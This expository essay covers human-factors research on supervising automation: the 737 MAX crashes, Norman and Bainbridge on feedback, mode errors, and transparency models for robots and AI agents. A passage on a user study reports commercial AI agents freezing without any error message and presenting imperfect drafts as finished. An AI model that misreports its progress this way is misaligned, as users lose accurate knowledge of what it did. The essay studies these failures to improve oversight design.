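# Transparency, explainability, feedback and literalism as problems of collaboration between people and autonomous systems

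## What goes wrong when people and autonomous systems work together

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include an airliner's autopilot, a warehouse robot and an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Usually a person gives the system a goal, watches its progress and steps in if things go badly, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. The person who directs, supervises or works alongside the system is the operator.

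Having a machine do the routine work while a human catches the errors is less safe than it looks, because catching the errors is the hard part. Before stepping in, an operator needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988 in three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A committee of the US National Academies adopted this definition in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). A pilot flying by hand gets much of this awareness through the controls, but one who has only been watching has to build it up from instruments, sometimes in seconds, just when the situation has stopped making sense.

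Researchers call the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies trace it to three causes: people monitor badly for long periods and come to trust the machine too much, the system gives them too little information about its work, and people engage less with a task that something else is doing. Better automation does not remove the problem and can make it worse. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that as automation becomes more advanced, the work left to people matters more and they get less practice at it. Later researchers described a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when it works but can make them worse when it fails. Automating less is not always possible. The US Air Force fits fighter aircraft with a system that takes the controls when a collision with the ground is imminent, because no pilot could approve the manoeuvre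 in time. The system has saved several lives, but it may also make pilots complacent.

### Four problems and one stalled robot

When airlines first introduced automated flight controls, Earl Wiener watched crews use them. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, recounts that the pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into the present situation and what would happen next. Much of the later research aims to give operators those answers, and it has split into several literatures, each starting from a different complaint.

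A small example separates the complaints. A hospital robot is carrying medicine to a ward, and it stops in a corridor.

If the system stops without giving a signal, the nurse waiting for the medicine finds out only by going to look. This is a problem of feedback because the system does not keep its operator informed, while it works, about what it is doing and how that is going. This information is more fully called activity feedback. It differs from outcome feedback, which tells a person afterwards what the right answer or the actual result was.

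Now suppose the robot does send the nurse the message "stopped". The nurse knows that it has stopped but cannot tell whether it is giving way to a trolley, running out of charge or abandoning the delivery, or whether it will move again in ten seconds. The robot is not transparent enough. Transparency is the extent to which an operator can see a system's current state, aims, reasoning and expected results while it works.

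Explainability is the extent to which a system can give reasons that a person can understand for a particular output or action. A robot lacks it if, for example, a technician who wants to know why it stopped at a certain spot can find only a column of sensor readings.

The robot may also have worked exactly as its makers intended. Its map was made before the ward moved down the hall, and according to the map it has arrived. This is a form of literalism called literal-minded automation, in which a system cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this danger in 1950, and David Woods has since studied it in many accidents. An instruction can also stall the robot. If somebody told it not to move while anyone was in the corridor, and a patient falls asleep on a bench there, the robot stands still all night. This form of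 literalism is called literal instruction following, which means doing what the words of an instruction say without inferring what the speaker left unsaid.

Fixing one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. The robot with the old map could report promptly, display its plan clearly and explain why it stopped, but still wrongly say in every message that the medicine had reached the ward.

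These definitions are not settled. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) says "transparency" has too many meanings to express a policy aim or a technical claim by itself, so researchers, companies and regulators misunderstand each other. The National Academies list organizational, process, data, algorithmic and decision transparency before they turn to what an operator needs. They then divide transparency into display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, and explainability, which provides the logic behind them in retrospect.

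Other authors distinguish transparency from explainability, and so do the chapters that follow. "Transparency" covers what the operator can see while the system works, and "explainability" covers the reasons the system can give for a particular action. The two overlap, since a live display can include some of the system's reasoning, but the distinction is useful because the two kinds of information reach people at different moments. The committee expects that operators under time pressure will mostly rely on the live display, and that explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion.

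### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Writers with quite different views of the subject cite the same two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8s: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a part in both.

The MAX was a new version, with larger engines, of an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing found in testing that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing wrote MCAS to counter this tendency. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose tilt raises or lowers the nose. Pilots also adjust the stabilizer, which is called trimming, so that they do not have to keep pushing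 or pulling on the control column.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps fully retracted. When the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down. It tilted the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, according to SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they finished trimming. MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

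Pilots knew none of this before the first accident. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had commercial reasons not to tell them. Boeing had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous model. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older speed-trim function, because a "new function" might require more certification work and training. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the crew manual, and the officials who agreed did not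 know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The aircraft was meant to alert crews when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which could have pointed them towards the cause. But the alert's software depended on an optional cockpit display, so the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, scheduled the repair for 2020 and did not tell its customers until after the first crash.

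On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to use the two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings to maintenance but did not mention the switches.

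The following morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Alerts then showed that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, as did the left and right altitude readings. The crew was still trying to work out which instruments to trust when it retracted the flaps, unknowingly arming MCAS.

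The pilots would have found it almost impossible to understand what happened next. In most cases of unwanted nose-down trim, pulling back on the column stops the trim motor. Boeing had disabled this cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to work against a pilot who was pulling back. As Barshi and colleagues explain, pulling back would therefore stop the autopilot's trim but not MCAS, so a pilot who could not tell which of them was moving the stabilizer could not predict the result. The captain kept the aircraft flying by trimming the nose up after each of 21 activations. He then handed the controls to the first officer, apparently without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

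Boeing had assumed that a crew in this position would recognise a runaway stabilizer and carry out a memorised procedure that includes the cutout switches. *The Skill Assumption* (van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues) argues that the crew probably knew the procedure well enough but lacked the cue to begin it. The checklist applies when the stabilizer moves "continuously", whereas MCAS worked in bursts. The 737's speed-trim system also normally produces short bursts of trim that no pilot has commanded. Boeing's simulator tests could not have exposed the difficulty because, according to the NTSB, they reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the stick shaker and other alerts that a bad sensor would set off. Even so, in a simulator in 2012, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, compared with the maximum of four that FAA guidance assumes, and judged the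 condition "catastrophic".

The second crew had more information. After the Lion Air crash the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual, and the NTSB notes that Boeing had given all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before flight 302. On 10 March 2019, shortly after that flight left Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the captain trimmed against it. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, with the nose tending to drop, and the switches had disabled the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. The crew appear from the recorder data to have turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. They made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into a dive that killed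 all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

### What the accidents are evidence for

People who see feedback as the main problem point out that nothing in the cockpit showed the crew when MCAS was acting. Endsley testified to the House committee that a display of each activation and its effect on trim would have given pilots key information. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the case as a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". That description fits because the crews could not see what was moving the stabilizer or what it would do next. The case can also be seen as a failure of explanation, since the crews received many alerts but no account of the single bad reading behind them. It can also be seen as a case of literalism, because the software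 did what its designers wanted for an aircraft close to a stall and could not detect that this aircraft was not close to one. People who start from the requirements for teamwork set out by Gary Klein and colleagues think Boeing badly designed how the crew and software would work together.

The case may not need any of these theories. Boeing let a single sensor trigger a powerful control, did not classify the function as safety-critical and tested it on generous assumptions, and the FAA still certified the aircraft. These are ordinary faults of engineering and certification with ordinary remedies. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, both crews would still have had to diagnose a stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds, but without MCAS pushing the nose down. The official findings give this reading a good deal of support. Indonesia's investigators called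 the design and its certification "inadequate", as The Phnom Penh Post reported, although they also listed nine contributing factors, which Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises as a chain that Boeing started but could not have completed alone. Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS and its false input as the probable cause in their final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB held that the crew's handling and the airline's preparation had also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*.

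The engineering explanation accounts well for why MCAS activated, but less well for why an experienced captain, with more than 5,100 hours on 737s, could counter the software 21 times without identifying it. Comparing the two sensors would have prevented these activations. But designers keep a human supervisor on board for the faults they did not foresee, and when one occurs, the supervisor still has to work out what the system is doing.

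Knowing about MCAS was also neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. The crew of 28 October had never heard of it and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who was free to watch. The Ethiopian crew had access to information about MCAS, threw the right switches and still lost the aircraft. Spare attention and a workable way to take back control both seem to have mattered, but we cannot tell how much each counted from three flights with different crews, especially when almost everything went wrong at once. That would take experiments in which researchers change one thing at a time.

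Views differ on three questions, and experiments bear on all of them. The first is whether showing operators more improves their performance. The MAX crews lacked one crucial piece of information and were overwhelmed by others, and the National Academies caution that greater transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the system. The second is whether explanations help people notice when the system is wrong. A stated reason can expose a bad inference, but it can also make a bad answer more persuasive and so add to overreliance, which is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. The third is whether a system should follow the words of its instructions or the intention behind them. The robot in the corridor should have driven quietly past the sleeping patient, but a robot that is free to reinterpret its orders may also drive past someone it should have waited for.

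## The view that operators get too little feedback

By the late 1980s, critics of automation often complained that machines had taken over so much of the work in cockpits and control rooms that the people in charge no longer knew what was going on. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) accepted this description but disputed the cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, he argued that the machines worked well under normal conditions and that the trouble came from how little information they gave their supervisors while doing so.

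Norman thought that the automation of his day had an intermediate level of intelligence, and that this was the worst level to have. An autopilot could take over the flying but could not handle every abnormal situation or give the running commentary that one pilot gives another. Designers could improve matters either by automating less and leaving the operator in control, or by building systems capable enough to keep the operator informed.

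An autopilot gets its own feedback by comparing the aircraft's actual heading or altitude with the one it is meant to hold, and it corrects any difference. A pilot who flies by hand is part of this loop and makes each correction. With the autopilot on, the loop works just as well without the pilot, so a designer can make the aircraft hold its heading without showing the crew how much the autopilot is correcting. Norman thought feedback to operators was so often missing largely because the automation works without it. Operators still need that feedback because equipment fails and unexpected things happen.

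### Three flights and two co-pilots

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control. The aircraft then rolled into a dive of 31,500 feet. The crew recovered, but the aircraft was severely damaged. According to Norman's 1989 account, the crew was unaware of the developing problem. In his retelling in *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* (Norman, 1992), the pilots had noticed the engine trouble and were starting to deal with it when the autopilot could no longer compensate. If the later version is right, the crew knew about the engine but had no warning that the autopilot was nearing its limit.

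The second case comes from a captain's voluntary report to a NASA safety database in 1987. Soon after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the fuel level in the right wing tank was falling, although all three engines were drawing from the tank in the aircraft's body. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the right wing, and the autopilot had been masking the imbalance, by then about 2,000 pounds, by turning the wheel.

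In principle, any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel move. *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* describes an informal repeat of the flight in a NASA simulator, while Norman watched from behind the pilots. Neither pilot noticed the wheel drifting, even though someone had clipped a chart to it and had to turn his head to read the chart. Simulated turbulence kept moving the wheel slightly in both directions, which masked the slow drift.

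Norman chose his third case because it involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft was approaching an airport on Cape Cod too low and too fast. The first officer told the captain that they were low and got no reply. The captain was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer and hardly ever answered such calls, so his silence seemed normal. In fact he was incapacitated, and either had already died of a heart attack or died in the crash that followed. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign a quiet collapse during simulated approaches. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

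Norman then asked his readers to imagine a captain who hands over the controls in one case to an autopilot and in another to a first officer flying by hand. To the captain, both arrangements are automatic. But if an engine were failing or a tank leaking, the first officer, unlike the autopilot, would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The first officer would not need to know the cause. In the fuel leak, the second officer did not understand the gauge reading either, but his puzzled comment was enough to make the captain investigate.

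This comparison is persuasive because, from the captain's point of view, the amount of automation stays the same and only the feedback changes. But it was a thought experiment, which Norman planned to test formally, and its first officer is idealised. On Cape Cod, the first officer spoke up, but nobody answered and he did not take over, so a remark helps only if the people involved will act on it.

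### The ironies behind the argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already explained why supervisors are badly placed to step in suddenly. Her examples came mostly from process plants, where designers automated whatever they could because they considered operators unreliable. This left operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the new tasks of monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

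Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may lose this skill, but will have to take control when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

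Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also odd to ask operators to check the computer's decisions when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

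Bainbridge also anticipated the China Airlines dive. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting changes in the variable it controls, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should monitor those variables for unusual movements and fail obviously.

Norman agreed with analyses of this kind but thought they showed that the automation was not powerful enough. Better feedback would reveal faults that automation hides and help operators keep their picture of the system up to date. It would do little for lost skill, since a well-informed operator can still be out of practice. Bainbridge recommended maintaining skill through a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have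 the least to do.

### When the system changes its own mode

The autopilots in these stories kept doing one thing for too long. By the late 1980s, airliners carried flight computers that could also switch between ways of operating, sometimes without a command from the pilot. Each way of operating is called a mode, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. A mode error occurs when a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

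*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives an example from the 1992 crash near Strasbourg. The pilot appears to have entered "33", meaning a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different descent mode, in which the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute. In one type of highly automated cockpit, the two kinds of target looked almost the same on the display, so a pilot had to check a label to know which one was active.

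Mode errors are harder to catch when the system has changed mode by itself. It may do so because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Woods and colleagues reconstruct how this may have contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude entered earlier, which put the automation into a mode for capturing that altitude.
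2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the capture mode was active, this also switched the automation to "open descent", in which the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose instead of adjusting engine thrust.
3. The cockpit display announced the new mode, but the pilot had no reason to expect a change and may not have been watching for one.
4. The pilot continued the approach as if the engines were still controlling speed. In open descent the aircraft could not hold both the selected speed and the correct glide path, and the guidance on the display led the pilot well below that path.
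5. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle and too little time to recover.

This aircraft had at least five ways to activate open descent, and three of them did not involve selecting it. Events like this are called automation surprises. The system does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain.

Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how well pilots normally keep track of modes, which accidents cannot show. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, they report a survey, observations of ten crews in training and a simulator experiment, all on the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly a programmed route and descent automatically.

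The survey went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Typically the pilot had set a climb or descent too steep for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, and the system switched to another mode, sometimes changing the vertical speed dramatically. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculates a climb or descent. One crew passed the point where the descent should have begun, and the aircraft stayed level because the computer still held an outdated cruising altitude. Airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. Because only 15 percent of the pilots replied, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

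Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for the experiment. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were about to finish their training on it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator with working cockpit displays, while an instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers included events meant to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding and asked them questions during quiet parts of the flight.

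Few pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked them how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle keeps pushing the engines towards takeoff power, so the pilot has to disconnect it as well as pull the throttles back. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting it. Only five expected to see both of the main mode indications that appear during the takeoff run. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals, although a controller might tell them to turn away at any moment to avoid another aircraft.

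During the final descent the researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Symbols disappeared from the main display to indicate the failure. Some pilots, though looking directly at that display, took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. Nobody measured the delays precisely.

The missing glideslope is the best evidence here for the feedback view, because the pilots were looking in the right place and the display still failed to alert them. The question about the abandoned takeoff mostly tested knowledge. Sarter and Woods blame both weak feedback and mistaken ideas about how the system works. They think weak feedback helps to sustain the mistaken ideas, because pilots who cannot see what the automation did have little chance to learn from it. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."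 But the experiment did not include an improved display, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that better feedback would solve it.

### Continuous signals and the risk of overload

Norman wanted systems to be "informative, yet nonintrusive", giving information continually during normal work instead of waiting for a failure. *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* describes how this might have worked on the China Airlines flight. The autopilot would first have given a casual message that the aircraft was pulling to the right more than normal. If the pull had kept growing, a chime and a more formal message would have warned the captain that the autopilot was close to its limit. To give both messages, the autopilot needed to detect only that its own corrections were getting larger, not that an engine was failing.

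Visual displays can work on the same principle. Woods and colleagues recommend that they show changes and events, set each reading beside related ones and make departures from the expected course easy to see. When an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, the controller responsible for the tanks was looking at a screen of 54 changing numbers. Within four seconds the pressure in one tank went from 996 pounds per square inch to 1,008 and then down to 19. Nobody noticed at the time, and the team took 54 minutes to work out that a tank had exploded. The necessary data were on the screen, but a graph of the pressure would have shown the collapse at a glance.

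*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) makes the same argument about current airliners. The paper says displays should show the crew the automation's state and current targets, what limits its ability to reach those targets, and whether it is approaching a boundary. They should also show whether the data are valid, whether the situation is operationally reasonable, and how to intervene. The list also applies to automation that works as designed but still causes trouble, as MCAS did when it acted on a false sensor reading.

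One objection to such a long list is that pilots already have too much to look at and listen to. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators. People can also miss signals when they are busy. *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* recounts how an airliner's crew, circling over the Florida Everglades, became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on. Somebody apparently bumped the control wheel, which disconnected the part of the autopilot that was holding the altitude. The cockpit recorder picked up the beep that signaled this, but the crew evidently did not hear it, and the aircraft slowly descended into the ground. Even useful aids can become a burden when there are too many of them. Pilots used to mark a critical speed with a tab on the airspeed dial, and instrument makers then built in five or more tabs, which pilots could confuse with one another.

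Norman replied that alarms are an example of how not to give feedback. Each instrument has a fixed threshold and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses it, whatever else is happening. A good colleague mentions a small oddity early and quietly, says more if it grows, and adjusts to how busy the others are. Norman wanted the amount and form of feedback to adapt in the same way.

He also admitted that nobody knew how to build this. A program that watched for one known problem, such as growing rudder corrections, would be easy to write, but the next accident would involve some other system. To notice the fuel leak, for example, a general monitor would have to infer from the valve settings that only one tank should be emptying. It would then have to report the problem without becoming what Norman called a nagging "back-seat driver". His reply shows that feedback need not overload people, but in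 1989 it offered little help to designers deciding what to display.

### Progress reports from AI agents

An AI agent can describe each step of its work in ordinary language, so its developers do not face the same technical obstacle. They still have to decide how much it should report, and when. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026; first released in 2025) compared people's experiences with two commercial agents that handled this differently. Manus typically outlined its steps first, then produced a detailed log with links to intermediate results. Users could also watch the computer it was controlling. Operator, which OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT, had a plainer chat window with a small preview of the computer screen. Both let the user take over the computer and hand it back.

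The 31 participants, all from the United States, often used chatbots but had never used an agent. In an hour-long session, each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers picked tasks they knew the agents could do and asked participants to think aloud. Most people completed their tasks reasonably well and liked the agents.

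Still, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Many users did not realise that it had failed, and some blamed their own computer's security settings or their own ignorance. One participant said, "I wasn't quite sure why it was failing."

Some participants also wanted more control while the agent was working. One asked for a pause button "if it's going off the rails", and another for a stop button. Manus accepted new instructions during a task, but some people missed the message about this, or hesitated to send any in case the agent lost its progress. Feedback is much less useful to someone who cannot act on it, so other researchers treat directability, the ease of changing what a system is doing, as a separate requirement.

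More reporting did not satisfy everyone either. Some participants wanted regular updates so that they could supervise the work, while others wanted only the finished result, and one of these complained of "almost an overwhelming amount of information". People in both groups found the logs hard to read because important milestones looked the same as routine steps. Shome and colleagues asked participants to rate each agent on a standard 100-point usability scale. Manus scored higher than Operator for making slides, 90.6 against 69.8, but lower for planning a holiday, 78.0 against 88.8. The groups were small and the products differed in many ways, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of progress reports, but they give some reason to doubt that the more detailed log was better for every task.

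Shome and colleagues recommend that agents show milestones, hide routine actions until the user asks for them, and adjust the amount of detail to the person and the task. They also recommend that agents clearly distinguish complete, blocked and uncertain work, and provide ways to pause, stop and undo it. This is close to what Norman asked for in 1989, and it has the same difficulty. An agent has to recognise that it is stuck before it can report it, and in the study agents sometimes repeated the same failing steps or presented imperfect drafts as finished. Norman wrote that an autopilot would need to monitor "its own monitoring abilities" to notice that its corrections were growing. Shome and colleagues propose measuring how well agents recognise that they are stuck, by counting how often an agent stalls or loops without recognising it and timing how long the user then needs to recover.

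## The view that operators must see the system's aims, reasoning and predictions

An operator who has to approve a plan before it is carried out needs more than progress reports. If a program proposes sending a certain drone along a certain route, the operator needs to know what the plan is meant to achieve, why the program selected it and what will probably happen. Researchers at US military laboratories worked on this problem in the 2010s because they expected one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. They treated transparency as a design task, which meant working out what an operator needs to know about a system and then building displays that show it during the work.

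*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model, usually shortened to SAT, for showing operators a system's aims, reasoning and predictions. An "agent" here is any software or robot that acts autonomously. The paper defines transparency as how well the interface lets an operator understand the system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By this definition, a system with very complicated software can still be transparent if its display is good enough.

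The model borrows its structure from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) and matches each with information that the system should provide:

- **Level 1:** its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty of the prediction.

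### One route at three levels

Chen and colleagues applied the model to IMPACT, a military project in which an operator picks a general type of mission and software works out which vehicles to send and how. The following made-up case uses display ideas from their report to show what each level adds. An operator needs a camera at a bridge within 30 minutes, and the planner proposes sending a ground robot.

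At level 1, a map shows the robot's position, fuel and speed, with the proposed route as a dashed line. The operator can check that the planner has the right bridge and up-to-date information about the robot, and can reject the plan if it does not. The operator also notices that another robot is closer to the bridge and that the route makes a long detour around a road, but cannot tell from the level 1 information whether these choices are mistakes.

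Level 2 adds the reasons. Larger icons mark vehicles that can arrive sooner, and more solid icons mark vehicles better equipped for the job. The closer robot has a large but faint icon because it would arrive quickly but lacks a suitable camera. A label on the map shows that the planner is avoiding the road because of a reported threat. The operator has just read a newer report that the road is safe, and can now see that the choice of robot is sound but the detour is not. The operator tells the planner to ignore that one constraint instead of accepting or rejecting the whole plan. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, give a similar example, in which a person who has information the system lacks removes an unimportant constraint from its plan.

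At level 3, the planner predicts that the robot will now arrive in 25 minutes. A wide margin around the path shows that it could take 40, because the last weather report is several hours old and rain would slow the robot. The goal and the reasons are good, but the plan may still fail. The operator can decide whether to accept that risk, send an aircraft instead or get a new weather report first.

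An interface does not have to show all three levels. In Endsley's account of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Skipping level 2 saves time, but in the bridge example it would have kept the operator from finding out that the planner was avoiding a safe road.

Uncertainty is hard to display well because people misjudge probabilities even when the numbers are correct. An increase in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, yet it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. People also tend to take more risks when they think about a choice in terms of losses than in terms of gains, so a display's wording can affect how much risk an operator accepts even if the numbers are the same. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using ranges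 and graphics instead of bare probabilities and, in military settings, showing the chance of success instead of the chance of failure.

### What the robot shows about itself and about people

Lyons (2013) had already argued for a broader list in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. People need information about the robot and its surroundings, which Lyons calls robot-to-human transparency. They also need to know what information the robot has about them and the team, which Lyons calls robot-of-human transparency. The first four models in the table belong to robot-to-human transparency and the last two to robot-of-human transparency. The examples, mostly adapted from Lyons, concern a flying robot that searches for disaster victims.

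| Model | What the robot shows | How this could help its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Its purpose and general rules of behaviour | The operator knows in advance when it might override an order |
| Task | Its current goal, step, progress, abilities and errors | Hovering is normal while it checks a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it should be flying home |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | If it relies on ground sensors that someone has tampered with, the operator can steer it by hand |
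| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | The operator expects it to detect less after it climbs to avoid an attack |
| Teamwork | Who is doing which task, and how much autonomy it has | The operator can predict what it will do without an order |
| Human state | Its estimate of the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue | The operator understands why it is offering to take over more work |

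Operators can learn some of this in training instead of from a screen. Lyons expects training to cover the robot's purpose and methods, and thinks displays would be useful for information that changes during a mission.

The human-state model matters most when a machine acts on its estimate of the person's state. When Lyons wrote, carmakers were already developing systems that could take control from a tired driver. If such a car does not show the driver that it has detected fatigue, the takeover may come as an automation surprise.

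### Two-way transparency

A driver who can see a wrong estimate still needs a way to correct it. With two-way (or bidirectional) transparency, the system shows its own state, intentions and reasons and also receives information about the operator's. Holder, Huang and colleagues define it in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* as the ability of both people and AI agents to get the information they need about the team and its work, understand it and predict what follows.

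Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the SAT model to include this exchange and to cover plans that keep changing. They imagine an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree and uses this experience to choose a clear route to the sign, but gets stuck in mud. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it adopts the new goal of getting out. This goal changes the relevant constraints and the vehicle's predictions. A display that updated only the goal would still show the operator the old reasoning and predictions.

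In the revised model the operator has a "privileged loop" into this process, and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction at any time. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge, just as the task becomes more urgent. Without having to write a complete plan, the operator can tell the planner to give more weight to speed and then look at its new plan, or suggest sending a drone and let the planner work out the consequences.

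One display from this research compares two plans side by side against the operator's priorities. This helps the operator choose, and it can also reveal that the planner is using the wrong priorities.

Buttons and sliders are enough for setting simple priorities, but a system must be much more capable to interpret free speech or infer what a person intends. The Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers, took a first step by displaying the squad actions it had registered. When Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues described it, controls for soldiers to change its priorities were still only planned. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have looked at how information from users reaches and changes the system than at what the system shows people.

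### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

These designs all display a system's workings so that people can see into it. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compared four models of this kind. But "transparent" can also mean nearly the opposite. A tool can be transparent in the way a clean window is, when its user sees only the task and doesn't notice the tool. A driver with good power steering, for example, thinks about the road and not the steering mechanism.

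According to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, many pilots set an autopilot's heading and altitude much as someone might select a floor in a lift. The same pilots would probably be uneasy if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman, the pilot who flies alongside and protects them. They would want to know whether the drone understood the threats as they did and whether it would help when needed.

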